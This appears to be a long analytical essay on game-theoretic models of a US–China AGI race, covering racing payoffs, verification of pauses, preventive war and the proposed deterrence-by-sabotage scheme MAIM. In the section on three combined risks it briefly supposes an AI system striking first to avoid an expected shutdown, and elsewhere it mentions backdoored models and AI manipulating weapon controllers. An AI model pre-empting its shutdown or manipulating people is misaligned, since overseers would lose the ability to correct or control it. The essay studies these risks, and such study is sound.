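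Root's last version adds dangers that accumulate as the race goes on: misuse, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers make cooperation possible, since the two countries may have reason to work together to stop that spread. They play much the same role as *c* in the earlier model, where the players also cooperate because they fear something besides each other.

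A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that such fear would probably not be enough. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but race because they are more afraid of losing. Because everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize, the commentary treats ignoring the danger as rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this idea mathematically, and its results depend on the payoffs a country faces when deciding whether to deploy its system.

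In RAND's model, a country can ignore the shared cost only if its rival will accelerate anyway. If the rival would have been cautious, the country that accelerates creates the danger itself and bears its full share of the cost. But a large enough prize can outweigh that cost. If *A* were 220 instead of 100, the left side would be 60, and a cost of 40 would no longer prevent a prisoner's dilemma.

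### When the players are not alike

RAND's model gives both countries the same payoffs and beliefs. If Washington instead puts the cost at 40 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does. Washington, knowing this, will accelerate too, so one government's low estimate is enough to start the race even though Washington would have preferred caution if Beijing had agreed.

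The countries may also start from different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose whether to pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they consider a catastrophe very damaging. If they do, they either pause whatever the other does or pause once they trust each other. In another case, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This outcome cannot happen in RAND's model, where accelerating is always the best response to a rival that accelerates.

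The size of the prize is just as uncertain. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country might gain more from coming second and copying the winner than from winning. The follower's benefit could matter even if it were smaller than the winner's. If *B* rose from 20 to 80 in the example above, the left side would fall from 24 to 6, and even a cost of 10 would make mutual caution stable. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely and use American advances, which would imply a high *B*.

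A country is not a single player either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. It assumes, from an AI Futures Project scenario, that they go from automating their own coding to surpassing the best human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent, though the comparison is only an illustration because it rests on those assumptions. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, which suggests that a government wanting caution would have to restrain all its leading companies at once. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but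 sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

People also may not weigh danger in the way these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game with a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Each unsafe move also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and an unplanned analysis found that they also tended to choose it more when they were behind. Heads of government may not behave like volunteers in a game, but the finding on risk is still a reason to doubt that a higher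 *c* would change behaviour as reliably as the algebra implies.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing would harm even the likely winner. They start from payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept: 3 for each country if neither races, 2 for each if both race, 4 for a country that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. They then give several reasons to lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1.

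AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways. It might escape control, or its owners might misuse it. A rival might start a preventive war. A series of disruptions might break down institutions, or people might gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors were doing so. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the first. If each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 23 per cent.

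Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Tests that reveal a danger are much less useful to a country that cannot risk stopping.

The prize may also be smaller than racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would let one country dominate the rest. A country might need to be many advances ahead to do that, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. They rate the security of AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can keep out the most capable states.

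Lowering the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 does not by itself change either country's best choice. Racing alone (4) still beats mutual restraint (3), and a mutual race (1) still beats holding back alone (0). The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as rankings, but if the numbers are taken literally, a country with the original payoffs does better by holding back when its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to match its choice. With the lower payoff, 67 per cent is enough.

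### Can anyone verify restraint?

Advocates of racing reply that a country could not rely on such matching, because its rival could cheat in secret. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two versions of this argument. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. The writer Hunter Ash points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and so can retaliate if attacked. If building a superintelligence amounts to using it, a state that discovers its rival's secret project too late has nothing to retaliate with.

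The post replies with a model much like RAND's. Suppose winning is worth *W*, losing control of AI is worth −*D*, and the winner loses control with probability *q*. If the other side has paused, racing has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance of it above 10 per cent makes a pause stable. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. But fear of losing does affect how much assurance a country wants before it pauses, and the post accepts that verification is the hard part.

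In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much verification a pause would need. In the model, two countries agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, cheating has an expected payoff of about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors can therefore deter violations even if they would miss most of them, though a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

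In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, and inspectors have to catch any secret project before it reaches the level at which the leader paused. At first, the project would need twelve months to close the six-month gap, because the follower initially gets about 80 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has fewer left to copy as it catches up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, and by month 19 the inspections cost more than the pause is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of inspections would delay that point to month 32, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

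Gan has no evidence for the main payoffs, so the dates are illustrative. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although the original leader would still reach the final stage first after resuming work. The model does show that verification can work for a while, so it is too simple to say that restraint cannot be verified. How long verification works depends on its cost and on how fast a cheat could advance.

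*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes that states begin by sharing the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their internal systems can do. The locations would help inspectors, but the updates might reveal that the race was close, the kind of knowledge Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous.

### What a sudden jump would change

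A jump could make a race safer if it put one side far ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity between the sides is total, a leader with a capability gap of 1 can choose complete safety without losing the race. If a rival then stole the leader's weights and cut the gap to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 90 per cent.

In RAND's repeated game, a jump in AI capability most directly changes *p*, the chance that AGI does not arrive in the current round. In the earlier example, caution lasted when *p* was 0.9. If a breakthrough lowers *p* to 0.5, AGI is two rounds away on average, and cheating is worth more than caution (67.5 versus 65). Punishment no longer deters cheating because too few rounds are likely to remain, even though the countries are no more hostile than before.

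A jump might also raise the stakes of coming first. If AI speeds up its own development, a little extra haste could decide the race, and the follower might get little from coming second. Suppose *x* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and *B* from 20 to 0. The left side of RAND's inequality rises from 24 to 40, so a shared cost of 30 would no longer make caution stable. But the same jump might also frighten both governments into raising their estimates of *c*, and the model does not determine which change would be larger.

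Inspectors would also have less time. Suppose they have a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project within twelve months. If a new training method lets the project catch up in two months, their chance of finding it in time falls to 6 per cent. To restore deterrence, they would need to detect violations at six times the previous rate, more than three times the highest rate the countries in Gan's example would be willing to pay for.

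## Why a sudden shift in power could invite attack

In most models of racing, countries choose only how fast to go. These models do not explain why a government would start a war that it expects to be ruinous for both sides. Political scientists usually explain this with the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a destructive way to divide something that two states could have divided by negotiation.

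### When a bargain cannot hold

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both states would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province's revenue, worth 1 a year for four years. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war would cost each state 0.1. Each can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 from fighting. An even split would give each 2, so both do better by making a deal.

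Anyone who explains a war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing. Fearon found essentially two obstacles. States have reason to bluff about their strength and resolve, so one may misjudge what the other would accept. There may also be a commitment problem, where a state can't bind itself to keep the deal later.

Now suppose one of the two states is about to pull ahead. The other, the declining state, has an even chance of winning a war this year but only a 0.1 chance from next year on. The rising state promises to keep splitting the prize evenly, but next year it would demand new terms, because it could expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 from a war over the remaining three years and only 1.5 from keeping its promise. By then the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so the rising state would not need to offer it more.

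The rising state could try to compensate its rival in advance, but the most it can hand over this year is the entire prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, while fighting now is worth 1.9, so it attacks. Neither state has misjudged anything, and both would have preferred a lasting even split. Powell (2006) makes the general point in *War as a Commitment Problem*. If the shift is large and rapid enough, the rising state is "certain to want to renege", and its rival foresees this and uses its strength while it still has it.

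The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, as these variations on the example show.

| The declining state's chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 next year | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | Attack |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.4 next year | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | Peace |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in equal steps over three years | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Peace |
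| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 next year | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |

A state that is declining gradually will still be strong enough next year to insist on decent terms, so it can wait. In the last row, war would do the attacker so much harm, as it might if the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons, that even a state that knows it will soon be weak is better off not fighting.

### Why promises about AI are hard to believe

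In an AI race, the declining state might be China, watching an American laboratory approach superintelligence, with its ability to refuse American demands at stake. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convincingly promise not to use such a system to threaten another country's survival.

They see two main obstacles to a believable promise of restraint. First, the penalties that would hold the United States to its word today, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of a large sum of money, might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore pose as a restrained one until it had the advantage. Second, even a sincere government cannot guarantee how its successors will act, or how its own intentions might change once it had overwhelming power. Private ownership of the laboratories might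 not reassure anyone either. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

Unlike the declining state in the example, a real government would not know exactly what is coming. Patell and Guest say it could doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. When the shift in the example is uncertain, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 42 per cent likely.

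Suppose a government thinks each of the three claims is 80 per cent likely and independent of the others. It then puts the chance that all three are true at 51 per cent, and attacks. If American assurances lower only the third figure, to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to 38 per cent and the government waits. A promise can therefore help to prevent a war even if the other side only partly believes it.

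### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. The revised version is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables it uses:

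- The expected shift in power, including how large and how fast it will be. In the example, this is the fall from 0.5 to 0.1.
- The effectiveness of the available ways to stop the rival.
- The cost of each of them.
- Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

RAND's study finds that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. They would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

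A government would have to hold several of these beliefs at once before attacking, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The bargaining example also suggests that winning the race could make a country more dangerous than losing it would. Suppose one state already has AGI and would win a war this year with a probability of 0.9, but its rival will have AGI next year, and the probability will then be 0.5. The fall is 0.4, the same as in the original example. By the same calculation, fighting now is worth 3.5 to the leader and peace at most 2.4, so it gains 1.1 by attacking, compared with 0.7 for the declining state in the original example. The leader gains more because attacking now secures a higher chance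 of winning, while its rival can still offer no more than one year's prize as compensation.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI may become can prepare for it, but they are also more likely to consider attacking.

Making an attack less effective can reduce the temptation to launch one. RAND's study suggests building dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres, so that the work does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. But such projects take years, and a rival that expected them to succeed would have a reason to strike before they were finished.

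### The Manhattan trap

The case for a national race to superintelligence depends on beliefs much like those RAND's study describes as dangerous. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments are rational and understand what is at stake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask how a rival would then respond to an American project.

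Superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore have reason to see a US project to build it as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before the project was complete, because a decisive advantage would leave them unable to deter the United States afterwards.

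All-out nuclear war would be as bad for a rival of the United States as losing the race, so the rival would look for a more limited attack. Katzke and Futerman suggest it could use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons. It would be gambling that Washington, which also wants to avoid nuclear war, would limit its response.

A rational government could take that gamble even if retaliation would be catastrophic. In the original example, attacking stops being worthwhile when its expected cost reaches 1. Suppose nuclear retaliation would cost 20, five times the value of the whole prize. A limited strike that costs 0.1 without retaliation would still be worthwhile if the attacker thought the chance of retaliation was below 4.5 per cent.

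Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a state might race without provoking an attack:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But this contradicts one of the assumptions behind the race.
- It might keep the project secret. But a project of this size would probably be impossible to hide.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expect to win. But the race would then be close, and the state could not count on winning it.

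The argument works best against people who are certain of both assumptions. A government with more doubts could join the race without attacking anyone, because a large AI programme costs far less than a war. In the example, a state that saw a 30 per cent chance of a decisive shift would not strike, but it might well think that chance justified building its own system. Rivals like these could race peacefully for years, until a visible breakthrough convinced one of them that the shift was coming.

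### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon challenges the assumption that AGI could give one nuclear power a decisive advantage over another. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let another country overrun it.

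Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

A country with AGI could escape this only by destroying its enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike or building an almost perfect defence. To succeed with a strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and hit them all at nearly the same time. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. It could not rehearse the operation, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds. The defender could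 make the task still harder with decoys.

Fearon expects a defence to face similar difficulties. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A state worried about hackers could disconnect its command systems from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed tables of random codes. He also passes on a colleague's idea that, if AI could track submarines in the open sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

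If Fearon is right, the losses from attacking in the bargaining example would be far greater than 0.1, and the coming shift in power would be much smaller, because a country with secure nuclear forces can still defend its vital interests after falling behind.

He still sees several dangers. AGI might weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted, and some of the remedies, such as hiding bombs in a rival's country, would themselves be dangerous. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He also grants that AGI-enhanced targeting might help a country seize territory that isn't vital to its opponent, and says this could matter, for example, in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

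Brundage, in the same volume, objects to using the Cold War as a guide. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas, contacts and agreements that made deterrence fairly stable, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what superintelligence could not do. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

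### Other reasons to hold back

Disbelief may prevent an attack for a time, since leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the same disbelief could make them underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. A sudden advance could also convince them that superintelligence is possible when they have little time left to consider anything but force.

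An attack might also fail. A preventive strike on a nuclear programme may need to destroy only one reactor, but a strike on an AI programme could leave behind copies of the weights, spare chips and the researchers. If the declining state in the example had a 30 per cent chance of success instead of 50, fighting would be worth 1.1, slightly less than peace, so the state would not attack. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. MAIM, a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on a more optimistic view of how easy sabotage would be.

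A follower that can catch up more easily by stealing the leader's models has less to fear from falling behind, so espionage could make it less likely to attack. But the leader would then expect to lose its advantage and have more reason to use it quickly, which could make the leader more likely to attack. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack by the leader the greater risk.

Experts disagree widely about how much these doubts matter. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at one extreme, with a high estimate of the chance of preventive conflict, and RAND's study at the other.

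### Is uncertainty or speed the greater danger?

Kreps and Brundage disagree about when the danger is greatest. Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make others feel less safe, especially if they cannot tell defence from offence. She blames such uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI could make the uncertainty worse, because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters.

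She therefore prefers fast development, as long as governments and companies publish enough about their tests and compute for others to follow their progress. AGI could then help prevent wars, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade. She recognises that a country that opened up alone could be at a disadvantage, so she suggests increasing transparency in small steps that others can verify.

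Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. One of his fears is a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash. Automated military systems would respond to each other so quickly that fighting would escalate before anyone understood what was happening. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

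Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. Forecasts from November 2026 are much closer to Brundage's. But the faster pace has not brought the openness Kreps wanted, since Anthropic withheld key evidence behind METR's estimate.

Openness would also address only one of the two obstacles to peace in Fearon's 1995 theory. It would make miscalculation less likely, but in the bargaining example both states have full information and still fight, because the rising state cannot commit to keeping a deal once it is stronger. Uncertainty can even keep the peace if it leaves a government less than 42 per cent sure that a decisive shift is coming. Whether more information would prevent an attack therefore depends on what it reveals. Test results showing that a rival's progress was ordinary would calm a nervous government, while proof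 of an intelligence explosion could alarm it further.

### The three risks together

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of its own AI. Efforts to reduce the first two risks can make the third worse.

A government that feared a disarming strike might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and such automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. But the AI might overlook something that people would grasp intuitively, or an adversary might manipulate it. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

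A similar commitment problem could arise between people and AI. People who expected an AI system to become too powerful to control would want to shut it down early. A system that anticipated this might act first, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan on similar grounds. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. Even if the plan worked, it could leave a would-be dictator inside the United States with extraordinary power.

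War could also start without any state deciding to stop a rival's AI programme. An AI race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars could draw in great powers on opposite sides. During the Cold War, leaders usually had hours to make decisions, and the superpowers could distance themselves from what their allies did. Faster, more automated warfare could remove both safeguards. The paper does not estimate how much this would raise the probability of a great-power war.

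Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States and China work together on AI safety, with the inclusion of Chinese experts in existing international forums as an important first step. They also favour sharing safety research, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. In the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research could reduce the risk of losing control and signal a wish to avoid a race. But it would do little about the commitment problem, because China would have as much reason to fear a superintelligence that reliably obeyed the United States.

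## Deterrence by sabotage and its alternatives

A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to attack the project, hoping the threat alone will make the rival hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, proposes a theory of deterrence based on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and escape retaliation.

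### What MAIM would deter

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance through AI. Rivals would have reason to fear such a project because a state that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the clearest example of what states should deter: an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

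A state that detected recursive self-improvement in a rival's AI project would start with covert sabotage and attack openly only if the project continued, so the other government could back down at each step. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for the public, describes a scenario in which the United States threatens sabotage because Beijing has taken the lead.

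Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed that states were already approaching this condition. Advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology as part of their job, so they need no new orders.

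The proposal also includes steps to make the arrangement safer. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance.

MAIM bears only a limited resemblance to MAD, because it threatens sabotage before a rival has attacked anyone rather than retaliation after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the saboteur need not be identifiable, since a developer who expects sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out.

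### Whether anyone could see the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the scheme against conditions from deterrence theory. For deterrence to work, a state must not be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a clear line, and its rivals must be able to tell when it crosses that line. The rivals must be able and willing to carry out their threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh the benefit of reaching the goal. The state's leaders must also weigh costs and benefits when they decide.

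Critics doubt that AI offers such a line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the goal in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, a laboratory's AI might run half of its experiments without supervision in January, 70 per cent in June and 90 per cent in December. Abecassis adds that a company can come closer to automated research without trying, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

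Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Blackouts and border crossings are rare and easy to notice, but AI research goes on every day inside private buildings, so a vague line there leaves much more room for error.

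AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China's AI progress. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

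Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Suppose also that an intelligence service would detect a real recursion 90 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. If the service raises the alarm, the chance that a recursion is under way is only 32 per cent, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

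Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Spying is a poor substitute because, as Arnold points out, an agent who can monitor a laboratory can also steal from it, and a state afraid of sabotage would spread false information to make its AI look weaker.

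Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this danger to the race to superintelligence and argue that it would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but it does not help a government decide whether an alarm is real.

### Whether sabotage would work

A state can deter a rival by denial, which means convincing it that its project would fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly a form of denial. Abecassis doubts that it would be effective enough to deter. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably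 affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips of several designs, run by several companies, would be harder to destroy all at once. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, mutual sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also challenged the scheme in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

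Delaney is less sure that a saboteur would need to hit so much. China might plant a hidden backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use its own AI for military purposes. At the extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the continent and set AI back by years. Such an attack would not be limited, but it could stop a project without the saboteur having to find every data centre.

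Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which abandons its programme to avoid an attack loses roughly what the attack would have destroyed. It may as well go ahead. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 20 to a state and trying to build it would use up resources worth 1. The state would gain on average by trying unless sabotage had more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping the project for good. If rivals would also inflict 15 in other damage whether or not the project survived, any chance above 20 per cent would be enough to make trying a net loss. Abecassis therefore expects that states would have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would make the scheme more effective and much more dangerous.

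The threat of retaliation can also deter the would-be saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such retaliation. To justify sabotage, it would also have to treat an ordinary commercial activity as a threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The hostile reaction to CNAS's suggestion of strikes on Chinese data centres in August 2026 indicates that norms had not changed much by then.

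Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Early sabotage would show that the state's rivals were serious, and the state would have to spend money on protection that could otherwise go to research. It might also choose a slower method if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions. But this approach depends on repeated sabotage as well as threats, and any act of sabotage could start a wider conflict.

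### Whether restraint would pay

A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. Before slowing down, the United States would need to believe that China would slow down too and that the sabotage would stop. Delaney thinks China might agree, because a government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American limits. If China kept racing while it sabotaged others, the United States would probably escalate.

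The threat of sabotage makes this assurance harder to give. To keep its threat credible, each side would want to maintain access to the other's networks during a slowdown, and it could use that access to resume the sabotage or steal a model without warning.

Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims, using the case in which the United States leads:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
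- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that events would unfold as the scheme describes. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would refuse to back down. Not all such confrontations would end in war, but Delaney's estimates make them only somewhat less likely than a successful slowdown. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the claims are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to retaliate.

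### What a very fast jump would do

MAIM assumes that rivals will have time to notice a recursion and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, the simulated time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence was about six months. If a rival's spies needed two months to confirm the recursion and its leaders needed a month to decide, three months would remain for a sequence of steps meant to let both sides reconsider. If the jump took six weeks, superintelligence would arrive before the spies had confirmed the recursion.

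The end of that period would be the worst time to attack. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could stop them from striking. A government that expected a fast jump would therefore want to act earlier, on weaker evidence, when it was more likely to be wrong. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it thinks the other is about to.

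MAIM works best when AI capability advances at a moderate speed. Delaney explains that if the jump is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain enough of an advantage for China to think an attack worthwhile.

A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that stealing a model's weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft can be quicker than destroying a network of data centres and requires no bombing. But it would give a second government a dangerous system and would not reduce the risk of losing control of it.

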